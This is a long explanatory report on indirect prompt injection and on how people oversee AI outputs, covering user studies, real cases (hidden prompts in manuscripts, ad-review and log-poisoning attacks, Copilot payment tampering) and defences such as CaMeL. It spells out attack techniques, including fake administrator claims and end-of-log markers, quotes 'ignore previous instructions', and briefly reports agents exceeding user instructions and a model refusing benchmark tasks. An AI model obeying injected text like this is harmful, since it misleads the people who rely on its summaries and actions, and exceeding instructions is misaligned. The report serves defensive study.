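Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, observed what people did and asked what they had noticed. They told 15 participants, none of them security professionals, that the study was a test of a new security chatbot, and had them use it to set up a Windows computer for working from home. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks, and then the researchers secretly replaced it with a malicious version for the last two.

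Lit and colleagues report that eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. They also report that participants completed 16 of the 30 malicious tasks using the bad advice. Those counts don't quite agree, since eight people following it twice and four following it once would make 20 tasks. The 16 may leave out tasks that people did not finish.

The order of the tasks varied, so five or six people rated the malicious chatbot on each topic.

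| Topic | The malicious advice | Trusted the chatbot | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Antivirus** | Run several programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| **Firewall** | Open two extra ports to outside connections | 3 | 3 |
| **Password** | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| **Encryption** | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| **Screen lock** | Turn it off, or set the longest possible delay | 1 | 5 |

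The numbers are very small, but the participants' comments support the pattern. People resisted advice that contradicted something they already knew. They could see why leaving a screen unlocked was risky in a job involving customers' names and addresses. Running two antivirus programs is a mistake, but it sounds like extra protection, and one participant called it "a smart move".

Some participants followed the instructions despite their distrust. One, who had no experience of her own to rely on, followed the firewall instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another said they disliked AI but still opened the ports.

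Participants also tended to trust the chatbot more when it correctly described where to find a setting, even if it was wrong about what to do there. This would help an attacker whose injection changes a single fact, because the rest of the answer would still be accurate and useful.

The researchers made the model malicious by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on examples of bad advice, not by injecting anything into its context. The difference may be slight to the person reading an answer, but this model gave bad advice persistently, whereas an injection might affect one answer in a hundred. The set-up also encouraged participants to follow the chatbot's advice. They had no internet access, and the instructions told them to finish each task "based on the advice" of the chatbot. One said he trusted it because he had been told to use it.

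An employee who asks about her own data may be less able to notice manipulation than these participants were. Most people know something about passwords before they ask a chatbot, but someone who requests a summary of 40 unread emails has nothing to compare it with.

### How people answer an agent's requests

Agents that ask before acting give another kind of account, a short description of what they are about to do. The user has to decide whether to believe it and whether to allow the action.

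Developers using Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because they read plans more closely, or because they have stronger opinions about how to build their software than about individual commands.

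Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

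The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in human reviewers doing badly, because it published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, with a sample of more than 1,000, the low figure is unlikely to be due to chance.

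Practitioners describe much the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests.

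They focused mainly on actions that change something. More than three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant permission if the agent would only read. This caution is sensible against accidents but protects poorly against prompt injection, because the agent takes in the hostile text by reading.

Careful reading also fails if the request doesn't reveal what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper, analyses 290 incident reports involving agents and files. One example is a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows any code inside the file to run. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had told the agent to stop asking. The reports cover only things that went wrong, so they don't show how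 often such requests lead to trouble.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that fatigue and technical language are not the whole explanation. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or rejected every action individually. A second group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent tried to act. They saw fewer requests than the first group, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. People had approved 133 of the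 148 unwanted actions that the agent carried out in the second group.

In Yan's study, the agent exceeded its instructions without an attacker's involvement, and the participants were not risking their own money or mail. But participants could see the task and a plain description of the action, which is more than many users of real agents get.

### How much AI output goes unchecked at work?

The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG ran the largest survey on the subject. It covered 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work and 66% relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

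The 66% figure is a share of people, not of AI answers, and it counts someone who let AI polish a birthday message the same as someone who sent out an unchecked contract. The survey responses are self-reported and nearly two years old, from before many companies had given agents access to their systems. The survey also asked about ordinary AI output, which is mostly not under attack. It still shows that an attacker would not need to find an unusually careless employee.

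### Can people trust AI too little?

In the same survey, almost half of the workers who used AI did not trust it (Desmarais, 2025, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it*). Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission.

Too much suspicion can also do harm, because people may ignore good advice or redo correct work. Lit and colleagues saw a few signs of this among participants, who distrusted the "good" chatbot in 8 of 42 ratings. One participant was unhappy when it correctly told him that the default firewall settings should be fine, because he had expected instructions for changing them. But most of the distrust was deserved, since five of the eight ratings concerned the screen lock, where even this chatbot had suggested long delays, in one case 45 minutes.

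This is weak evidence of excessive distrust, and none of these studies was designed to measure it. In Yan's experiment, people still let the agent complete most of the actions their tasks required, so refusing too much was not the main problem there.

General distrust doesn't necessarily protect anyone either. The survey found distrust and unchecked use in the same workforce, and some of Lit and colleagues' participants followed advice they doubted. To stop an attack, an employee has to doubt the particular false answer and have the time and means to check it.

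### Would checking every source help?

Matthew Sutton, a solution architect at the company Advai, raised this problem at a demonstration in London in 2025. Computer Weekly's *How AI can attack corporate decision-making* reports his example of a supplier who hides instructions in a bid, knowing the customer will use an AI system to summarise it. The instructions could make the summary favour that bid or leave out its rivals. Sutton thought people should question the sources that an AI system gives for its answers, but said that checking them every time would be unrealistic and would make the tool less useful.

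His objection is hard to answer for long documents. Suppose a bid takes 40 minutes to read and its AI summary takes five. An employee who reads the whole bid to check the summary spends 45 minutes on a job that used to take 40.

It is weaker where one fact matters and the employee can look it up quickly. The HAT-Lab results fit this distinction. When interrupting alerts replaced the static disclaimer, the rate of noticing rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search, where a glance at the spelling or a citation could reveal the problem. The rate rose less for the travel comparison, where the agent had added $10 to a competitor's fare (from 7.9% to 15%), and for the email task (from 9.3% to 15%). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking.

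Where the attacker put the falsehood also affects what a check can find. In the hiring task, the visible CV did not support the agent's praise, so a recruiter who read it could have spotted the mismatch. In the malicious software package task, the attacker had planted the recommendation in a developer guide that the agent consulted, so a programmer who checked the agent's answer against that guide would have found no mismatch.

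## How does a manipulated account of data reach operational systems?

If an employee believes a manipulated AI summary, she can act on it by paying a supplier or awarding a contract. She does this in operational systems, the software whose records and commands run the organisation, such as its payment, hiring and procurement systems. An attacker who misleads her can therefore change those systems through an AI feature that has no access to them.

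### What gets lost on the way

Suppose a council invites bids for a cleaning contract. One company hides a line in its bid telling any AI system to report that the company meets every safety requirement.

1. An AI feature summarises the bid and reports that the company meets the requirements. The summary leaves out the hidden line, whose wording would have given the attack away.
2. An official reads the summary and decides on a safety score of 9 out of 10. The score leaves out her reason for it and the fact that she didn't open the bid.
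3. She enters the score in the procurement system, which records her name and the time. Unless somebody designed it to, the system doesn't record that an AI feature supplied the claim.
4. The system adds up the scores and creates an order for the winner. It treats this 9 like any other.

The record attributes the bidder's claim to the official. A filter for injected instructions might have caught the hidden line in the bid, but it would find nothing in the procurement system, because a score of 9 isn't an instruction. If another AI feature later searches the council's records for reliable suppliers, it will treat the score as internal data, and a rule to ignore text from outsiders won't exclude it.

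*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a scenario in which a coding agent keeps records of which code libraries have worked. An attacker adds false reports to these records, saying that secure libraries failed and a malicious one succeeded, and the agent then recommends the malicious library to other users. The false reports contain no instructions, so this isn't prompt injection, but a false score could mislead later software just as easily.

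The evidence for this path varies by field, and none of it is a confirmed crime that succeeded from start to finish.

| Field | Kind of evidence | What goes into the record | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Procurement** | Scenario | A score for a bid | A contract |
| **Academic manuscripts** | Attacks and experiments | A review | Acceptance of the paper |
| **Advertisement review** | Attack, with no known success | An approval | The advertisement runs |
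| **Security logs** | Experiments | A closed alert | The intrusion continues |
| **Payment details** | Experiment | An account number | A transfer to the attacker |
| **Industrial control** | Scenario | A maintenance decision | A change to physical equipment |

### Bids

Matthew Sutton's example of a supplier who hides instructions in a bid is hypothetical, and Computer Weekly reports no test of how often it would work. Sutton pointed out that many people could try it because it takes no advanced programming skill.

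A bidder also has advantages over someone who sends hostile emails. The buyer has to read the bid, so the bidder doesn't need to get it past a spam filter or hope that a search retrieves it. Buyers often publish their criteria, so the bidder can word the instruction to match them. An instruction to ignore rival bids works only if the model reads the bids together, but an instruction to exaggerate the bidder's own merits works even if the model reads each bid separately.

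### Manuscripts

Academic peer review provides the best evidence, because researchers have found both the hidden instructions and reviews that hidden instructions had altered.

In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) with concealed instructions to AI reviewers. Nature independently found 18 as well, by authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Most of the instructions only demanded a positive review. The most elaborate listed strengths to praise and told the model to mention only small, easily fixed weaknesses. Lin regards 18 as a minimum, since authors could hide an instruction in the version they submit for review and remove it before publishing.

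Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that a real trap wouldn't ask for praise. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar view in a 2025 statement, comparing the authors to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one (quoted in Willison, 2025).

These were real attempts, but at least one of the instructions seems to have had very little effect. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, added that instruction to two papers that a conference had rejected and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each version. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The reviews still listed weaknesses. The researchers then wrote stronger instructions with tags meant to draw the model's attention, and these generally worked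 when tested on 26 rejected papers. Lin cites another experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

An AI-written review affects a paper only if a reviewer submits it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes ICML's check on how often reviewers submitted such reviews in 2026. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in any review. The chance of picking a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review with both phrases was almost certainly written by a model following the instruction.

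This method, with a person checking every case, identified 795 AI reviews, about 1% of all reviews. They came from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI at all. The true number was probably higher, because the method caught only people who copied the output carelessly, and it had become public before most of the review period. In tests before the deadline, most models had followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

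The organisers' phrases were harmless, and a reviewer might have noticed unexpected praise for a bad paper. Even so, this is strong evidence that hidden text can pass through a model into hundreds of records that people submit as their own work.

Readers who notice a hidden instruction can also be wrong about who wrote it. NeurIPS, another AI conference, used the same kind of trap in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, discovered the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word document. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, but changed his mind after finding one in a second paper.

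Authors can influence AI reviewers without hiding anything in their papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. A filter for hidden instructions can't detect such rewriting, and it is hard to distinguish manipulation from good writing.

### Advertisements

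*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on systems that check advertisements. A live web page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained a hidden message to an AI reviewer that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, with the word "APPROVED" repeated several times.

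If an AI checker accepted this, the platform's records would list the advertisement as approved, and its other software could show it to customers, who would never see the text that got it approved. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed checker, so the page is evidence only of an attempt.

Unit 42 rates attacks by the attacker's intent. It rates this attack "high" because the attacker wants money, and manipulated hiring decisions "medium". These ratings are a poor guide to an organisation's own losses, because a bad appointment or contract could easily cost it more than a pair of glasses costs a customer.

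### Security logs

Security analysts look for intrusions by reading logs of the requests that reach an organisation's servers. Whoever sends a request writes part of its log entry. For example, a browser sends a short "user agent" text describing itself, and an attacker can replace that text with anything. If the analyst uses AI to read the logs, the attacker can put instructions for the AI in the log entries that record the attack.

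In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on artificial logs. Each test included 120 malicious entries. The model had no tools and could only label an entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if, for instance, the model labelled a malicious entry as benign or left the intrusion out of its summary. The table shows the most successful kind of attack for each task. The defence marked the log fields as untrusted data and limited the model to a few fixed answers.

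| Task | Success without a defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Label** | 68% | 33% |
| **Summary** | 96% | 38% |
| **Recommended response** | 39% | 20% |

A plain order to ignore previous instructions never changed a label. A false claim to come from the security team's administrator was the most effective way to get a malicious entry labelled benign. For summaries, the most effective method was a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict that the entry was benign.

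Most of the successful summaries misled through omission or mild wording. The researchers counted no explicit "benign" labels among the undefended summaries behind the 96% figure, so a monitor that checked only for such labels would have missed them all. That count may depend on how they defined a label, because a summary in their example of a successful attack calls the entry benign. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and a newer one might do much better.

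A real product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, had a similar weakness. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how text in a web request entered a customer's logs and altered Gemini's summary of them. The user could trigger this with an ordinary question about the latest activity, and would see the hostile text only by opening "Additional prompt details". By March 2025 Google had stopped these summaries from displaying working links. This change blocked the phishing link in the demonstration but would not necessarily correct a false description of an intrusion.

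An attacker could also use the logs to make an organisation act when it shouldn't. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that analysts could receive invented signs of an intrusion from a system they trust because its other findings are sound. If an analyst then blocked a supplier's internet address, the firewall would cut off the supplier. The firewall's records would show a routine change by the security team.

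### Payment details

At the Black Hat conference in 2024, Michael Bargury of Zenity demonstrated an attack on payment details. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reports that he could use an email to make Copilot replace a correct bank account number with an attacker's, without changing the reference information. According to Futurism, he needed no account in the organisation, and the employee didn't have to open the email. Fortune (2024) points out that several of his other attacks required access to somebody's mailbox.

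This was an experiment in changing what Copilot told an employee, who would still have had to make the payment. As with the £18,400 invoice, a number saved in the supplier's record could misdirect later payments too, even if Microsoft had fixed Copilot by then.

Criminals can also deceive the employee directly. Microsoft (2026) describes a September campaign in which criminals posed as a chief executive and sent a forged invoice for a ServiceNow software subscription, asking for a transfer to accounts they controlled. The resulting record could look the same as one left by an attack on Copilot.

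### Industrial control

A false account of data could cause physical harm at a power station or water treatment plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency CISA wrote with Australian and other partner agencies, covers the computers that control such plants. It lists prompt injection among the risks and warns that false information could lead decision makers to create unsafe conditions, damage equipment or halt production. It describes no case in which an injection did this.

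CISA explains that plants tend to use LLMs in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant, and other kinds of machine learning near the equipment, such as models that predict faults from sensor readings. An injection is therefore more likely to affect the equipment through an employee's decision than through a direct command from the LLM.

For example, a contractor's inspection report might contain hidden text that makes an AI summary describe a worn generator as sound. An engineer reads the summary and postpones the repair in the maintenance system, and the generator keeps running until it fails. CISA recommends that data move only out of the plant, so that an attacker can't use the AI system as a way in. One-way transfer wouldn't prevent this failure, because the engineer would still use the false summary to make decisions about the plant.

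Unlike the council official, she can check the machine. CISA suggests validating AI output with other sensors or human senses, and a contractor who can falsify a report usually can't also change how much the generator vibrates. Even so, the agencies state that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

### How this differs from an agent acting directly

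| | Employee acts on a false summary | Agent acts on hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | As fast as she decides, from minutes to weeks | Often seconds |
| **Scale** | One decision at a time, unless other systems reuse the record | As many actions as its tools and limits allow |
| **Accountability** | Usually falls first on the employee | Falls on the organisation, perhaps with a dispute with the supplier |
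| **Log** | An ordinary entry by an authorised person | The agent's actions and, if the organisation keeps it, the text it read |
| **Reversal** | Requires finding each decision that relied on the entry | Requires undoing each action, where that is possible |

An agent is more dangerous than an employee because it acts faster and on a larger scale. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control of equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. An employee decides more slowly, which leaves time for a colleague or a second document to reveal the mistake.

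Investigating, however, is easier when an agent made the change than when an employee did. A good agent log can show that the agent read a certain invoice and then changed an account number. When an employee makes the change, the AI feature's log and the payment system's log may share only her name and an approximate time. CISA recommends that logs identify AI systems separately from human users, but this doesn't help if the employee types in the AI feature's result herself.

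Making the employee accountable doesn't solve the problem either. ICLR, another AI conference, holds reviewers who use an LLM "ultimately responsible" for its output. ICML went further and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers it had caught. That seems fair for people who broke a promise not to use AI, but it is harder to justify punishing an employee whose manager told her to use the summary and gave her no time to check it.

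ICML could also reverse the damage unusually well, because the hidden phrases identified the affected reviews. It deleted those reviews, although some papers then needed new reviewers. A criminal's injection does not mark the output it affects in this way. Correcting a supplier's account number takes a minute, but recovering money already sent to the wrong account can be impossible, and a council that has awarded a contract may have to break it to reconsider the bids.

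Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found web pages with complete PayPal payment instructions for AI agents. Forcepoint considers a browser AI "low-risk" if it can only summarise, but this assessment does not account for employees who act on the summaries.

### Doesn't ordinary AI error do the same damage?

AI systems also make mistakes without any attacker, and a false score can have the same effect whatever caused it. In Collu and colleagues' first test, GPT-4o rated both rejected papers at 8 or more before anyone had added an injection, so a reviewer who relied on those ratings would have been misled without an attack. Ordinary errors are probably far more common than attacks in most offices, and opening the original document can reveal both.

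However, an attacker chooses the error, and some checks work only because most errors are random. The international bank account numbers used in Europe contain two check digits, so a number with random digits has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing the check, but an attacker's real account number always passes. Similarly, random errors in a hundred bid summaries will help some suppliers and hurt others, while an injected error always helps the supplier who planted it.

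The attacker also chooses where the error occurs. Suppose an organisation produces 1,000 AI summaries a year and has someone check a random 50 against their sources. If 20 of the summaries contain ordinary errors, the check has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. If a bidder manipulates only the summary of the year's largest contract, the check has a 5% chance of including it. If the check misses that summary, the organisation could conclude that its summaries are reliable.

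An ordinary error in a summary of security logs could affect any entry, but it would usually affect a harmless one, because most traffic is harmless. In Pandey and Bhujang's attack, the request that carries the intrusion also carries the instruction to hide it, so the summary is most likely to be wrong about the entries the analyst most needs to see. Their results also suggest that ordinary errors were rare in this test. The model labelled none of the 120 malicious entries as benign when the added text was an ineffective kind of injection, compared with 68% when the text claimed an administrator's authority. The ineffective text might itself have made the model more likely to label entries as malicious, so a test with no added text would have been a better comparison.

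## Which safeguards suit which deployment?

The safeguards change three terms in the formula for expected harm. Training a model, marking untrusted text and detecting attacks lower *p*, the chance that an injection works. Permissions, limits on outbound traffic and isolation lower *C*, the damage it can do. Approval, logging and independent checks raise *d*, the chance that somebody catches it.

An attacker who adapts can undo the gains from some safeguards but not others. The payment agent that read 20,000 items and paid without approval had an expected harm of £5,000. A filter that stopped 95% of attacks would reduce this to £250. A £1,000 limit on payments to new accounts would reduce it to £100, if each successful attack produced one payment. An attacker who found a wording that the filter always missed would remove the filter's benefit. The limit would still hold, because the code that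 enforces it compares two numbers and doesn't read the invoice.

### Training, marking and detection

Developers can mark outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions. David C reports that Microsoft found this made injection harder. He adds that even putting the text inside XML tags (labels that structure a document) can help. He is wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers have endless ways to reword them.

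Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second* and found that most failed against attackers who adapted to them.

The big developers hardly dispute this, and some of their own researchers worked on that paper. OpenAI concedes that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. It therefore keeps searching for new attacks, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. It uses reinforcement learning to train models to attack its browser agent, and these models learn from which of their attempts succeed. When OpenAI finds a new kind of attack, it trains the agent to resist it and uses the record of the attack to improve its monitoring, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* explains.

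This approach probably contributes to the low attack rates in recent system cards. But OpenAI can train only against attacks it has found or thought of, and a better attacker can find many more, as the tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed.

Detection may also be getting harder. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. Such attacks are hard to filter because they can look like ordinary requests, as the EchoLeak email did.

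Two newer defences examine the agent's actions as well as the text. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent's next step after a tool returns outside text, with any instructions removed from that text. If the agent no longer takes the same action, the software treats the text as the likely cause, cleans it and lets the task continue. No attack succeeded in the paper's tests on AgentDojo, and the agents completed an average of 76.10% of tasks under attack.

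The software raised false alarms in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases. At those rates, a company whose agents did 1,000 harmless tasks a day would have 21 to 52 false alarms daily, probably far more than its real attacks. These false alarms would do less harm than those from a filter that stops the task, since the agent can usually carry on.

*APEX* (2026) turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, and permitted sources for the values in each action, before the agent reads any outside text. The software blocks actions that don't fit the list and plants unique decoy values in outside text to reveal when the agent uses information it shouldn't. No attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. The researchers' own adaptive attacks also failed.

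These results are promising, but most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also started with reported attack success rates near zero. A company should therefore wait for outsiders to attack the new defences before relying on them.

### CaMeL, or fixing the plan in advance

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) assumes that injections will sometimes fool a model. The paper's system, CaMeL, uses ordinary code to decide which data may go where. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to separate a model that plans and can use tools from one that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

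Suppose a clerk asks a CaMeL agent to pay the £18,400 invoice with the attacker's account number in hidden text.

1. The planning model receives her request and descriptions of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program to open the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and opens the invoice.
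3. The reading model extracts the amount and account number. The hidden text can make it return the attacker's number, but can't add another payment, because the planning model has already written the program and never sees the invoice.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these labels "capabilities".
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter applies the company's policy, a rule written in code. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the supplier record, it blocks this payment, because the number came from the invoice.

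Without the policy in step 5, the attacker would get the £18,400. The fixed plan protects only the choice and order of actions. Somebody has to write the right policies to protect the values used in those actions, and this policy would also block payments to an honest supplier that had changed banks, until an employee updated its record.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many ordinary tasks agents could still complete with CaMeL. The tests used systems in which one agent delegates work to others, with CaMeL running in each agent and no policies switched on. The table shows the share of tasks completed without and with CaMeL when nobody was attacking.

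| Model | Office, banking and travel tasks | Industrial equipment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5** | 91.1% → 84.4% | 88.4% → 67.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 86.6% → 73.2% | 87.5% → 82.1% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 78.4% → 38.1% | 81.2% → 64.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 76.3% → 42.3% | 75.9% → 55.4% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 27.8% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 20.5% |

Fable 5's result for office, banking and travel covers only 45 tasks because the researchers left out the 52 it refused. They suspect it recognised the benchmark as a prompt injection test.

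Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search returns something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program. It couldn't easily handle "do what Maria asks in her latest email", because the email determines the steps. Developers also have to document exactly what each tool returns, so the planning model can write code for results it will never see.

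Stronger models generally lost less, so the loss may shrink as models improve. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task, which makes it more expensive to run.

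In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successful attacks occurred when text passed from one agent to another.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with a request to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants' details. One agent fetched the details from a database in which an attacker had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. Although each agent had CaMeL, the messaging agent treated the entire request, including the attacker's instruction, as coming from its user. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

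Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass data separately from instructions. No attack then succeeded, but GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of the office, banking and travel tasks, down from 73.2%. The model had also resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so in this test CaMeL reduced task completion without a measured gain in security. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded against the unprotected model.

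Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect in this way, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with many branches to cover whatever the screen might show. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add actions but could choose between the planned ones. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan included dismissing cookie notices.

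CaMeL still seems to be a research system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) called it a "promising prototype" that needed more work before commercial use. Google researchers helped create it, but Gavish does not include it in his April 2026 account of Google Workspace's defences.

### One model for each CV

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose six designs that give up some flexibility for security. They start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. One of the designs, called map-reduce, suits the recruitment system in David C's example:

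1. A model turns the job description into fixed criteria, such as years of experience and whether the candidate has a relevant degree.
2. The software gives each CV to a separate model call, which has no tools and never sees the other CVs.
3. Each call fills in a form that accepts only numbers or yes-or-no answers. Ordinary code rejects anything else, so an instruction can't get through.
4. Ordinary code ranks the candidates from the completed forms.

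A hidden line in one CV can't make the system reject the other candidates, but it can make the model enter 20 years of experience for someone who has two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this risk because a candidate could also move up the ranking by sending a particularly good-looking CV. That seems too generous to the design. A recruiter can question a false claim on the page, but with a hidden line the visible CV may be honest while the form is wrong. The researchers also suggest having the model point to the passage behind each answer, which would let the recruiter catch the mismatch.

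The recruiter has to know in advance what matters, and the ranking leaves out any strength that doesn't fit the form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe these drawbacks but didn't measure how many tasks their designs complete. Their ten case studies are proposals, so they don't show whether products use the designs.

Two of their other designs suit customer-service chatbots. In the simplest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as finding the customer's last order. In the other, the software removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. If someone asked for a car at a silly price, the model would turn the request into a database search, then use only the results to write a reply listing current offers. The software would already have removed Bakke's instruction to agree with everything. Both designs make the chatbot less helpful to a customer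 with an unusual question.

### Should the model lose its privileges when it reads?

David C's rule, taken from Willison and Bista, lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give several example requests to an email assistant that are useful for testing how much the assistant could still do under this rule.

An AI feature that summarises a single email from a stranger is easy to restrict, because it needs no access to the rest of the mailbox. The stranger may still be able to make the summary false.

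An email agent can also handle the request "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week." Ordinary code can identify the collaborators by counting messages, so the model doesn't have to read any. The code should count only messages the user has sent, because otherwise a stranger could get onto the list by sending the user many emails.

A question about the status of a project is much harder. The answer may depend on emails from colleagues and from a supplier. The supplier has no right to read the colleagues' emails, so a model that has read the supplier's email shouldn't open them. Reading the colleagues' emails first doesn't solve the problem, because their contents are already in the context when the supplier's text arrives. The company could give each author's emails to a separate model call, as with the CVs, but a useful status report is hard to reduce to numbers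 and yes-or-no answers.

The rule prevents the assistant from using the employee's other mail to reply to an email "with the information the sender is requesting". The sender can't search the employee's mailbox. The employee could get around this restriction by specifying the information herself, for example by asking the assistant to send the delivery date. The assistant could then find the date before it reads anything from the sender.

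The software also has to identify who wrote the text, and the sender's address isn't enough to do that. A colleague may forward a stranger's email, or an attacker may have taken over a supplier's account.

The rule is therefore worth considering when designing an assistant, but too strict to apply automatically to a mixed inbox. CaMeL's labels are more flexible. The assistant could use both the supplier's email and the colleagues' emails, and a policy would check only whether the supplier may read the information in the outgoing reply. If not, the software could block the reply or ask the employee. The assistant could do more useful work this way, but the company would have to maintain the labels and policies.

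### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft do now

Gavish describes several layers of defence in Google Workspace. Fixed rules require user confirmation, clean up web addresses and control "tool chaining", presumably meaning which tools an agent may use one after another. Google can change these rules centrally, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also generates variants of known attacks, uses them to retrain its detectors and Gemini itself, and tests products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence. Gavish reports that this training has reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no figures, so customers can't tell how much risk remains.

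According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch mode", which asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as payments. OpenAI also advises users to give the agent specific instructions instead of telling it to take "whatever action is needed".

Logged-out mode is the most dependable of these measures because a hijacked agent can't send messages from an account it can't open, but the agent can't do legitimate work there either. Watch mode depends on the user noticing bad requests, which people often miss. Specific instructions may make an injection less likely to work, but no code enforces them.

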